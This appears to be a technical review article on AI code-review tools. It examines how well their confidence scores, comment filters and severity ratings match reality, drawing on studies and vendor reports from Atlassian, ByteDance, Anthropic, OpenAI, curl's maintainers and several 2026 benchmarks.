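The software company Atlassian trained a small language model on more than 53,000 comments to predict whether a developer will change the line after seeing the comment. The model gives each new comment a score from 0 to 1, and Atlassian chose the cutoff by testing alternatives on live users. When comments were filtered this way, developers changed the code after 40% to 45% of them, close to the 45% for comments by human reviewers.

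This model takes only the text of the comment as input, so it cannot check whether the flaw exists in the code. It can learn that developers tend to act on comments about missing null checks and ignore comments about naming, but it would give two identically worded comments the same score even if one were right and the other wrong. The score therefore reflects the kind of comment, which helps filter out noise but is nearly useless for distinguishing a real bug from a convincing false alarm of the same kind.

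Atlassian's experience also shows that a threshold can become outdated. When the company extended the tool from a few of its code bases to all of them, the share of comments that led to a change fell from about 40% to 33%, and recovered only after Atlassian retrained the filter on more varied data. Changing the comment-writing model from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 3.5 made little difference.

ByteDance has published the most informative numbers. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's AI code reviewer, which has over 12,000 weekly users. One model, trained on 219 review rules, writes the comments, and a second trained model filters them with a yes-or-no decision on each. In a test on 1,397 code samples, 767 of which broke a rule, the filter raised precision from 57.0% to 65.6% but lowered recall from 45.5% to 39.8%.

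A yes or no is a confidence score with two levels, and these percentages are enough to work out how often each level is right. A recall of 45.5% on 767 violations means 349 correct comments, and at a precision of 57.0% that is 349 out of 612. The same arithmetic gives 305 out of 465 for the comments the filter kept, and subtraction gives the ones it dropped:

| Filter's answer | Comments | Correct | Share correct |
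| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep | 465 | 305 | 66% |
| Drop | 147 | 44 | 30% |

A comment the filter approved was thus about twice as likely to be correct as one it rejected. The filter is useful but far from decisive, since it removed only 103 of the 263 wrong comments, and three in ten of the comments it rejected were correct. Its AUROC works out to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

Some caution is in order about "correct". An LLM judge decided whether each comment matched the known violation, so a comment about some other real flaw counted as wrong. The judge was also the model from which ByteDance had built both the reviewer and the filter. (The paper's running text gives slightly different precision figures, 54.5% without the filter and 67.1% with it.)

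The filter's approval was much less reliable on another model's comments. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote them, precision was 10.1% without the filter and 10.6% with it. This may be partly because ByteDance hadn't trained Qwen on its rules, so Qwen commented on real problems that the rules don't cover. Even so, the reliability of a "keep" also depends on the reviewer, since it was right 66% of the time for one and 11% for another. Anyone who changes the model that proposes findings should recheck the scores, even though Atlassian had better results.

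Sun and colleagues also compared ways of training the filter, using another 400 comments. A filter trained to answer only yes or no had a precision of 63.3% and kept 77.5% of the correct comments. A filter trained to answer and then give reasons had a precision of 77.1% and kept 69.0%. Those figures imply AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.74, so training with explanations made the filter better at separating correct comments from incorrect ones, not just stricter. The explanations don't slow the filter down, because the system needs only the first word of the answer. A filter that reasoned before answering kept 81.8% of the correct comments, but its precision was only 65.8% and it took 31 seconds per comment instead of 1.7.

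The model's probability for that first word could have served as a graded confidence score. ByteDance's system outputs only the yes or no.

Production teams can measure calibration. *RuleForge* (2026) describes a system that writes rules for detecting attacks on websites, in which an LLM judge scores its confidence in each rule. The developers evaluated those scores with calibration error, AUROC and a plot of predicted confidence against actual accuracy. However, the judge scores detection rules rather than review findings.

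### Do findings that recur hold up better?

Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times and Muse Spark 1.3 five times on the same 20 code bases. The runs had almost the same precision and recall, but on average only 57% of the findings from one Luna run appeared in another. For Muse Spark, the figure was 63%.

Findings that appeared in all ten Luna runs were more likely to match a bug that maintainers later fixed (10.5%, compared with 7.0% in an average run). But maintainers had fixed only some of the real bugs, so a match depends on a maintainer noticing the bug and thinking it worth fixing, as well as on the finding being real. The higher rate may reflect how important or noticeable the bugs are more than whether the findings are real.

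Agreement between different models is weaker evidence that a flaw is real than it seems. Among the bugs that maintainers fixed, other models also reported 87% of those Luna found in all nine runs, but only 5% of those it never found. Models evidently tend to notice the same bugs. They could also make the same mistakes, in which case five models reporting the same flaw would be much weaker evidence than five independent opinions.

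Unstable findings also make Uber's figure of 65% addressed harder to interpret. Uber reruns its reviewer five times on the final version of the code and counts a comment as addressed if no rerun produces a similar one. This works for comments the reviewer makes nearly every time. But if the reviewer makes a comment in only one run out of ten, the chance that all five reruns omit it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, even if the developer changed nothing. If false alarms recur less often than real bugs, as seems likely, this method will count some false alarms as addressed.

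### Predicting which lines need editing

Gros and Devanbu, in their study from December 2025, compared stated confidence, repeated samples and probes on the same task. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote solutions to 1,775 programming problems, most of them self-contained exercises and 200 of them functions from real GitHub projects. When a solution failed its tests, two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, looked for the smallest change that would make it pass. The lines that changed were the ones that needed editing. (If neither model found a fix, the researchers used the differences from a known correct solution where one existed, and otherwise discarded the problem.)

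Each method then gave every line a probability that it could stay unchanged. For stated confidence, the model reasoned about its own code and listed a number for each line. For repeated samples, the model solved the problem five more times, and confidence in a piece of code was the share of those solutions that also contained it. The probes read the activations of Qwen models with 0.5 billion or 7 billion parameters, so for GPT-4o's code they read a different, smaller model. The baseline was the probability that the model that wrote the code had assigned to the least likely token (word fragment) in the line.

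The table shows results for GPT-4o's code. "Rescaled" means after Platt scaling, which uses labeled examples to fit a two-parameter curve from raw scores to outcomes.

| Method | AUROC, all problems | Skill score, raw | Skill score, rescaled | AUROC, GitHub only | Skill score, rescaled, GitHub only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | 0.61 | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
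| Repeated samples | 0.72 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Probe (0.5B model) | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Probe (7B model) | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

The probes' skill score of about 0.2 means that their squared error was about 20% lower than the error from always guessing the overall share of lines that could stay. For comparison, correcting the labels in the earlier example of 100 findings to 70% and 30% would give a skill score of 0.15. A score of 0.2 is therefore useful, but it leaves most of the uncertainty in place.

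Across all the problems, asking GPT-4o for a number ranked the lines almost as well as probing did (0.75 against 0.76 to 0.78). The raw numbers were so badly scaled that a constant guess would have done better, but rescaling them recovered most of the difference.

The ranking changed on the GitHub problems, which most resemble real work. Stated confidence and the probes were barely useful there, while repeated samples did as well as the probes did overall. One reason the probes did worse is that the researchers had trained them only on the other three sets of problems, to test whether they would transfer. Another may be that the overall figures overstate how useful the probes are. GPT-4o solved 85% of the problems in the easiest set and 24% of those from GitHub, so a probe that recognised only which set a line came from would beat a constant guess. Gros and Devanbu also acknowledge that they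 had no clean held-out test set, so some overfitting is possible.

For a team with its own code base and no labeled data, repeated samples look like the safer way to rank lines. The team would still need some labels to turn the rankings into probabilities, because the raw scores from repeated samples were so miscalibrated that they did worse than a constant guess.

Other studies also give little reason to trust a model's raw stated confidence in its judgements of code. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* found that models were still overconfident at six different randomness settings, and that they were worse calibrated on whole code bases than on isolated tasks. *VibeCheck* (2026) had models evaluate automatically written software tests and found a correlation of 0.21 between an evaluator's confidence and the quality of the tests. With 60 data points,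 the 95% interval ran from −0.05 to 0.44, so the true correlation could be zero.

Predicting which lines need editing is similar to judging review findings, but easier in one respect. Every line gets a score, including many that are obviously fine and easy to rank above the broken ones. Reviewers report a finding only when something already looks wrong to them, which removes these obvious cases, so the same method would probably have a lower AUROC on findings than on lines.

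A finding also has to explain what is wrong, whereas a line score only has to point to the right place. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 265 real code changes that had introduced security holes. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the hole but gave a different explanation. For example, one change to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that the program would later free. All eight models reported a problem in the affected file, but four called it a memory leak and the GPT models called it a logic error.

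The researchers also gave the models the same changes with the security hole repaired. Over 90% of the reports with any findings still named a file where the hole had been. Even if a confidence score for the location was high and well calibrated on the unrepaired code, a developer who took it as confidence in the explanation could look for the wrong bug.

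## Do code reviewers' severity ratings match how much a flaw matters?

A reviewer can explain a real flaw correctly but misjudge how much it matters. In security, where outsiders often re-rate the findings, AI reviewers overstate severity more often than they understate it. The size of this imbalance depends largely on who re-rates the findings and which ones they see.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes two flaws that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, rated critical and the affected projects rated lower. One was in Temporal Server, which runs long jobs for separate groups of users. The model based its rating on an attacker's ability to interfere with another group's jobs. Temporal's maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10, which is low, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and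 could reach only jobs they knew about. The other flaw was in MinIO, a storage system. An outside security firm rated it high, and MinIO settled on medium because the attacker would already need a master credential and could then only read data.

A flaw's severity depends on its consequences, how hard it is to trigger, and what the software is for. A crash on malformed input is a nuisance in a tool that one person runs by hand, but it causes an outage in a server that thousands of people rely on. A model can work out many of the consequences from the code, but the code often doesn't show who holds which credentials or how people install the program.

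Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a reviewer that rates severity mainly by a flaw's consequences. "Critical" means the flaw will cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it, "warning" means a measurable regression or a concrete risk, and "suggestion" means an improvement worth considering. To account for how hard a flaw is to trigger, Cloudflare separately tells its security reviewer not to report theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions. A coordinating model then reassesses the severity of all findings from up to seven specialised reviewers. One critical finding blocks a change, but one warning in an otherwise clean change doesn't, so overrating a single flaw can hold up a developer's work.

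### Each project sets its own scale

Anthropic's Code Review tags bugs as Important, Nit or Pre-existing. The first two tags are advice about whether to fix a bug before merging. Pre-existing replaces a severity level, so an old data leak and an old rounding error get the same tag.

The default definition of Important suits software that customers depend on. A team can replace it by adding a REVIEW.md file to its code base. The service copies the file's text into every reviewing agent's instructions, where it takes priority over the defaults. Anthropic's example for a company's server software reserves Important for findings that would break behaviour, leak data or prevent the team from undoing a release. It classifies a log message that contains personal information as Important, and style and naming complaints as nits at most. Anthropic suggests that a much narrower definition might suit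 a prototype or a collection of documentation. A team can also broaden the definition by promoting every violation of its general project instructions from Nit, the default, to Important.

The same finding can thus deserve different labels in two projects, even if everyone agrees on the facts. Human raters who check these labels need the same file the reviewer had. Otherwise they will mark some labels wrong even though those labels follow the team's policy.

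### Anthropic's ratings against outside experts'

In the first comparison for Mythos Preview, expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the reports and were within one level in 98% (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*).

Those reports weren't a random sample. Before any person saw a report, Anthropic asked another copy of the model whether the bug was "real and interesting", to drop suspected false alarms and minor bugs. Anthropic then sent the contractors the most severe of the remaining bugs.

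Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026), an update on the company's programme for securing important software with Mythos Preview, reports a larger set of results. The model had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and of high or critical severity.

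This time the sample included false alarms, so the 62.4% reflects both false alarms and real flaws that were rated too severely. Of the 1,587 findings that were real, 1,094 (69%) kept their high or critical rating.

By November the ratings seemed much better again. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the vulnerabilities it has reported, which covers Mythos Preview and other Claude models. As of 2 November, it compared Claude's first rating with an outside firm's for 1,868 findings that had completed the firms' checks:

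| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total | Same rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 | 56% |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 | 96% |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 | 91% |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 | 79% |

Claude and the firms chose the same severity level for 88.0% of the findings. Cohen's kappa was 0.78, compared with 0.31 between two scientists judging whether a criticism of a paper was significant. Claude rated 169 findings higher than the firms did and 56 lower. Its "critical" label was the least reliable, since the firms lowered 132 of its 302 "critical" ratings, mostly to "high".

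Anthropic also reports that 97.9% of the ratings were within one level, which sounds better than it is. A reviewer that labeled every one of these findings "high" would have been within one level on 97.1% of them. (It would have matched exactly on only 65%, so the 88.0% does reflect some judgement.)

The larger problem is that the table doesn't match the results from May. In the table, the firms agreed that 1,373 of the 1,430 findings Claude rated high or critical belonged in that range, or 96%, compared with 69% in May. The table goes back to November 2025, so it should include the May findings, even if newer models might be better at rating severity. It can include at most 57 real findings that Claude rated high or critical and a firm rated lower. May's results alone had 493, so at least 436 of them are missing, unless the firms later changed their ratings.

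Cases where a firm rated a flaw lower than Claude did are probably missing because of how Anthropic chooses what to report. The table covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a list of flaws it has reported to maintainers or plans to, and Anthropic prioritizes high and critical ones. If Claude rates a flaw high and the firm rates it medium, the flaw gets lower priority and may never reach the ledger, which would remove a disagreement the table is supposed to count. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real by November, and the table contains fewer than a third of that number.

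Some of the gap may have other causes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that its count of real findings includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix, and the firms may not have rated the severity of all of those. Still, 69% is a better estimate than 96% of how often a high or critical label is right when the flaw is real.

Even the 69% figure may be too high. Echo, a software-security company whose analysis was reported by Help Net Security, doubts that the reviewed findings were a random sample. The raters also may not have been fully independent. Anthropic describes their job as reproducing each issue and "re-assessing" its severity, which suggests that they knew the model's rating, and people who see a first answer tend to stay close to it.

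Much less is known about under-rating. Of the 1,900 candidates the firms had reviewed by May, only about 150 came from the 16,817 that the model rated medium or low. Three of the 34 findings in the ledger that Claude rated low turned out to be critical, but this doesn't show how common under-rating is, because a low-rated finding is much more likely to reach the ledger if a firm has raised it to critical.

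### Maintainers are less impressed

Maintainers know best how others use their program, and they rate the same kinds of finding lower than the firms do. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines the findings on Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that high. These overall shares don't show how the two ratings compared on each finding. But even if Claude had also rated high or critical every finding that the maintainers did, the maintainers would have agreed with only 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings (51.3 divided by 91.5), so 56% is the upper limit.

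Echo compared the model's severity ratings for 27 individual vulnerabilities with those from maintainers and independent scorers. All 27 had published security identifiers, so false alarms were already excluded. The ratings differed for 14 vulnerabilities, and the model's rating was too high for 13 of them. Only one of the model's eight critical ratings was upheld.

Both samples include only flaws that somebody rated. A maintainer usually rates a flaw's severity by publishing a security advisory, and has no reason to publish one for a report that seems to describe an ordinary bug. The samples may therefore omit the model's worst over-ratings. But maintainers might play down flaws in their own software, and Garrity's employer and Echo both sell security products. Garrity also complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (June 2026) that the ledger leaves out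 the inputs behind each rating, so the model, the firms and the maintainers may have used different standards.

Anthropic's explanation is that maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw, and that the firms take this context into account. That is surely part of the reason, and it fits Temporal and MinIO. But missing context should cause errors in both directions, unless the model defaults to the worst case. The samples also contribute to the imbalance, because the model had rated 23 of Echo's 27 flaws high or critical, which leaves little room to under-rate them.

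Some of the disagreement occurs even when the context is the same. The security company Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model gave different severity rankings when testers reran the same prompt. If the model rates a flaw critical in one run and medium in the next, at least one rating is wrong by any fixed standard.

### Real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities

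The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program, have published verdicts on two batches of findings from Anthropic's models. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the first. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's code and sent the project a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of review, the project's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated its severity low. Three others were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug.

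In that report, the model was better at recognising bugs than at deciding whether they were security problems. It described about twenty bugs in all, most of which it hadn't called vulnerabilities, and Stenberg, curl's lead developer, found barely any false positives among them.

The second batch, in November, shows this more clearly. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects for security holes, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. In Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers' verdicts on all 45 were:

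| curl's verdict | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The five included the finding that the scanner had rated medium. If "ordinary bug" counts as a level below low, the scanner chose the right level for four of the 41 real problems and rated the other 37 one level too high. Those errors were small, but handling a vulnerability takes more work than fixing a bug because the project has to write and publish a security advisory.

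People who report vulnerabilities to curl exaggerate too. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the reports turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of the scanner's. The comparison is a little unfair to the scanner because curl had since raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have qualified a few months earlier.

That change is another example of local policy. Stenberg says that curl no longer uses CVSS, the standard formula that scores vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, and that its security team instead pools its knowledge to choose a rough severity level. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives examples of problems the project doesn't consider vulnerabilities. A scanner could at least read those examples before assigning a rating, although they wouldn't settle every case. The maintainers will reconsider a severity level if someone argues convincingly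 against it.

### Would checking the findings more carefully help?

Running a program to confirm a bug helps a great deal with ruling out false alarms, but much less with judging severity. Carlini and colleagues note that memory errors are easy to verify because a standard tool can detect them while the program runs. When Anthropic used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for bugs in the Firefox browser, all 112 that it sent to Firefox's developers were real. Such a test shows that the program goes wrong on a particular input, but not whether an attacker could supply that input to a normal installation or what they would gain by it.

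A reviewer can avoid false alarms equally well in two settings but rate severity much worse in one of them. The scanner's reports to curl included code to reproduce the problems, and 91% described something real, the same share as among the high and critical findings that the security firms checked in May. Among the real flaws, the severity ratings held up for 69% of those the firms checked and 10% of those reported to curl. The gap is partly due to definitions, because the 69% counts any flaw that stayed high or critical, while the 10% counts only flaws that kept their exact level.

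Checking a flaw's severity requires information about the project it affects, which OpenAI's security scanner, Codex Security, tries to collect. The scanner first describes what the project does, what it trusts and where it is exposed, and the project's developers can correct this description. It then rates flaws against the description, tests them in an isolated copy of the software where possible, and revises the description when a user changes a rating. OpenAI said in March 2026 that, during the trial period, it had reduced the rate of findings with over-reported severity by more than 90% and the rate of false positives by more than 50%.

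If that is right, over-rating can be fixed, and more easily than false alarms. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the original rate, the number of findings or who decided that a severity was too high. A 90% reduction could be a drop from 50% to 5%, or from 10% to 1%. It is also unclear whether a false alarm with a high rating counts as over-reported. If it does, removing false alarms would improve both figures. A scanner can also reduce over-rating by lowering all its labels, so the figure means little without the rate of under-rating.

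As evidence that Codex Security keeps noise down, OpenAI reports that it found critical issues in under 0.1% of 1.2 million recent code changes. This shows that the scanner rarely uses the critical label, but most of its 792 critical findings could still be wrong.

### Why the top level goes wrong most often

Models also over-rate severity outside security. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) studied factual errors in the answers of 21 openly available models. Pairs of LLM judges scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication), using a reference answer and a detailed scale. In a pilot, a human expert also scored 100 of the answers. The judges rated as severe (2.5 or above) every answer that the expert did, but they gave that rating to about five times as many answers as the expert.

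Wang's percentages imply that the expert called only two answers severe, while the judges called 11 severe. The judges caught both of the expert's, but two cases are weak evidence of a perfect detection rate, since the 95% interval runs from 16% to 100%. At a lower cutoff of 2.0, the judges flagged 24 answers and caught all eight that the expert called severe.

A larger check also found that the judges overstated severity. An expert reviewed 340 answers that the judges had scored exactly 2.0, a moderate error, and decided that 33.5% of them deserved 0 or 0.5. Some of these were correct answers with many caveats, and others had rounded a number differently from the reference answer. Human raters also over-rated errors, but less often, at 13.7%. The judges were much better at ranking answers, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with those of each of three human raters.

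The pilot also helps explain why "critical" does so badly in Anthropic's table. The judges wrongly called 9 of the 98 milder answers severe, or 9%. That isn't a terrible error rate, but with only two severe answers to find, the mistakes outnumbered them. Claude's error rate was similar: of the 1,679 findings that the firms rated below critical, it called 132 critical, or 8%. Its critical labels were right 56% of the time, compared with 18% for the judges' severe ones, mainly because critical flaws made up 10% of its sample and severe answers only 2% of theirs. Had critical flaws also been 2% of Claude's sample, with the same error rates, its critical labels would have been right only 19% of the time:

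$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.079} = 0.19$$

(The 0.90 is the share of the firms' critical findings that Claude also rated critical.)

When severe flaws are rare, we should therefore expect any imperfect reviewer to over-rate flaws at the top of the scale. This also bears on a dispute over curl. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that some people in the industry attributed the result more to curl's robust security than to the model's limitations. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl in under a year. With few serious flaws left to find in a code base like that, a larger share of the alarming labels will be wrong even if the model's judgement is as good as it is elsewhere. The same will happen to any team that uses these tools well, because each serious flaw it fixes makes the next "critical" label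 less likely to be right.

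## What do code reviewers miss when they raise fewer false alarms?

A reviewer can raise fewer false alarms by withholding its doubtful findings, but some of those will be real flaws. It can also get better at telling real flaws from imagined ones, in which case it needn't miss more than before. OpenAI has tried both approaches, first with CriticGPT in June 2024 and then with its Codex reviewer. Several benchmarks from 2026 give an idea of what reviewers miss when they raise fewer false alarms.

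### CriticGPT's bonus for each problem

CriticGPT is a model from the GPT-4 family that criticises short pieces of code, mostly written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it mainly on planted errors:

1. A contractor edited ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in review.
2. The contractor ran an existing AI critic three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once.
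3. The contractor compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each one found the planted bug, missed anything serious, included a nitpick or invented a problem, and how good it was overall.
4. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

This training made CriticGPT cautious. On naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code, it made fewer false claims than ChatGPT did as a critic, but it could also be less thorough. The researchers found that, apart from this caution, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely planted, so it would miss some flaws however obvious they were.

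To make the critiques more thorough, the researchers added a search. The program forces CriticGPT to quote a piece of the code, which commits it to raising a problem there, and generates four versions of the critique. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and extends each in four ways, for four rounds in total. That gives 4 critiques in the first round and 8 in each of the other three, or 28. The program then picks the critique with the highest value of

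$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of problems highlighted}$$

where $\lambda$ is a bonus for each problem. Suppose a critique with two problems has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five problems has a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, and the short critique wins. With a bonus of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, and the long one wins. The switch happens at 0.2, which is how much the score falls for each extra problem. The bonus therefore sets how far the reward score may fall in exchange for one more problem.

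OpenAI tried four bonuses, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five problems. As the bonus rose, contractors found the critiques more thorough but more likely to contain an invented problem or a nitpick. The four settings trace a curve, and a team can choose a point on it without retraining the model. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which point was best. The curve counts nitpicks and invented problems together, so it doesn't show how many of the extra complaints were false.

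### People and CriticGPT together

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts did better than any point on the model's curve. They were about as thorough as the model alone but made fewer false claims. Contractors who worked without the model made even fewer false claims but missed much more. Those who edited drafts often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so most of the benefit probably came from people recognising bad comments. The median contractor spent about 50 minutes on each critique, even though the pieces of code were short.

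The reward score could help with some of this sorting. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", and had people check the problems it raised. Critiques with high reward scores were more likely to identify a real problem and less likely to include an invented one. This is early evidence that a computed score can rank critiques by accuracy, although the paper gives no figures. The score also covers a whole critique, so it can't show which of the listed problems is invented.

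Confidence that code is clean was less useful. OpenAI trained separate classifiers to predict whether code contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A team that skipped review whenever such a classifier was confident the code was clean would have missed those bugs.

### The Codex reviewer

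Trębacz and colleagues describe CriticGPT as unsuitable for deployment, partly because it had no access to the rest of a project's code. Their 2025 Codex reviewer moves along a similar curve depending on whether a developer's written instructions ask for "only the most critical and certain" problems or for as many as possible. The strict instruction requires both high severity and high confidence, so a reviewer that follows it will leave out minor problems it is sure of, but also potentially disastrous ones it is unsure of.

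OpenAI chose to accept somewhat lower recall in the deployed version because developers stop using a noisy tool. It also found ways to improve precision and recall together. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. When it could also search the whole code base and run programs, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further. For example, a changed function may look as if it will crash on an empty list. A reviewer that can look up every caller may find that they all check for empty lists, which removes a false alarm, or that one doesn't, which confirms a real bug.

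Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. As with other tools, this doesn't prove the flaws were real, especially since authors often had help from Codex, which makes it easy to act on a doubtful comment. The rate was 46% for comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for those written by people. The reviewer may be less accurate on code from its own underlying model, or people who delegate the writing may also pay less attention to the review. The rate doesn't measure missed bugs, and a reviewer could raise it by commenting only on the most obvious ones.

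### What extra computation buys

OpenAI also varied how much computation the reviewer could use, testing it on issues that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small budget, the new reviewer found a large share of the serious issues. Trębacz and colleagues report that more computation mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms, but that a small budget reduced recall more for Codex-written code than for human-written code.

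That would be important for confidence labels, but OpenAI gives no calibration figures. Nobody could calculate them from the test set either, because it contains only confirmed issues. The recall figures are probably too high, since the test also leaves out any flaw that the earlier reviewer overlooked.

Computation had a different effect when Paina and colleagues had agents search whole code bases for bugs. At its lowest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Luna reported 2,027 findings and recovered 5.3% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. At its highest, it reported 6,636 and recovered 17.3%. The share of findings that matched a fix stayed at about 7%, while the cost rose from $8 to $131. A whole code base has more bugs to find than a single pull request, so extra effort can keep finding them for longer.

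The same study shows that a reviewer that reports fewer findings isn't necessarily more accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol reported 6,675 findings at medium effort and Claude Sonnet 5 reported 3,472. The panel of LLM judges confirmed at least 89% of a sample of Sol's findings and at most 73% of a sample of Sonnet's.

### Which issues the quieter tools leave out

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, compared four review tools that comment at very different rates. Their benchmark, c-CRAB, uses 234 comments that human reviewers made on 184 pull requests. A language model turned each comment into a test that fails on the original code and passes once the author addresses the comment. To score a tool, the researchers had a coding agent revise the code based on the tool's comments, then ran the tests.

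Forty-two of the tests run the code and check what it does. The other 192 inspect its text, for example to see whether it now uses a different type of database field.

| Tool | Comments per pull request | Behaviour tests passed (of 42) | Text tests passed (of 192) | All tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 16 | 59 | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 13 | 45 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 16 | 38 | 23.1% |
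| Codex | 1.8 | 16 | 31 | 20.1% |

Codex made about a quarter as many comments as Claude Code but passed just as many behaviour tests, falling behind only on the text tests. This suggests that a tool that comments less mostly leaves out advice about how code should be written, while still flagging code that does the wrong thing. With only 42 behaviour tests, though, the benchmark could easily miss a real difference of a few bugs.

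The text tests also depend on the fix a tool suggests, not just on whether it noticed the flaw. In one case, a human reviewer wanted a field to have no length limit because users might run out of space. Claude Code flagged the same limit but suggested raising it, so the revised code failed the test. The tests may also overstate what a tool caught, because every extra comment gives the coding agent another reason to change something, and some of those changes might pass a test by luck.

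Claude Code made 1,336 comments and passed 75 tests, while Codex made 324 and passed 47. The 1,012 extra comments brought a net gain of 28 issues, or one for every 36 comments. Most of the extra comments probably weren't false. Two annotators checked 92 comments from the four tools and judged 84% of them useful. The share was 78% for the tool with the most comments in the sample and 88% for the other three combined, a difference that could be due to chance. The main drawback of the tools that comment more may be the time it takes to read their comments.

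No tool raised most of the human reviewers' concerns, however many comments it made. Together, the four tools passed 97 of the 234 tests (41.5%). The human comments passed every test, but only because the researchers discarded any comment that hadn't led the coding agent to a passing fix. The tools did worst on documentation and design, and passed between 8% and 27% of the tests about maintainability. Comments on these topics often depend on a project's conventions. For example, one reviewer asked for a particular way of detecting the computing environment because the rest of the project did it that way.

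*OpenCodeReview* (2026) also reports more false alarms at higher recall. Its system drops comments that the changed code directly contradicts, and reaches a precision of 25% to 38% with a recall of 12% to 20%. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max, had a recall of 23% to 29% but a precision of only 7% to 8%. At the midpoints of these ranges, Claude Code made about 30 extra comments for each extra known issue it found. With the newer Opus 4.8, Claude Code made far fewer comments, and its recall fell to 13% while its precision rose to 16%. The upgrade thus changed the balance between misses and false alarms, which a team might not notice if it tracked only one of them.

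### Serious bugs among the misses

CR-Bench-v2 tests whether reviewers that raise fewer false alarms miss only minor flaws, using 174 pull requests that each introduced one known bug. Pereira and colleagues found that the best systems caught about a third of the bugs. These were GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, both set up to criticise and revise their own reviews.

Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, caught 8.1% of the bugs, or about 14 of 174. Yet LLM judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful, compared with 72.6% for GPT-5-mini, which caught four times as many bugs. A developer who sees only the comments would probably think well of Gemini, because the comments don't show which bugs it missed.

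The stronger models caught high-severity bugs more often than medium-severity ones. GPT-5.2 caught 45.8% of the high-severity bugs and 27.0% of the medium ones, and GPT-5-mini caught 48.8% and 26.0%. GPT-5.2 still missed about 30 of the 56 high-severity bugs. Two smaller open models showed no clear difference by severity. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the severity levels from the bug reports and fixes, and there are too few low-severity bugs to draw conclusions about them.

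When GPT-5.2 criticised its own review, it found about five more high-severity bugs and two more medium-severity ones. Without self-criticism, it caught 37.5% of the high-severity bugs and 25.4% of the medium-severity ones.

### Does a second look add noise?

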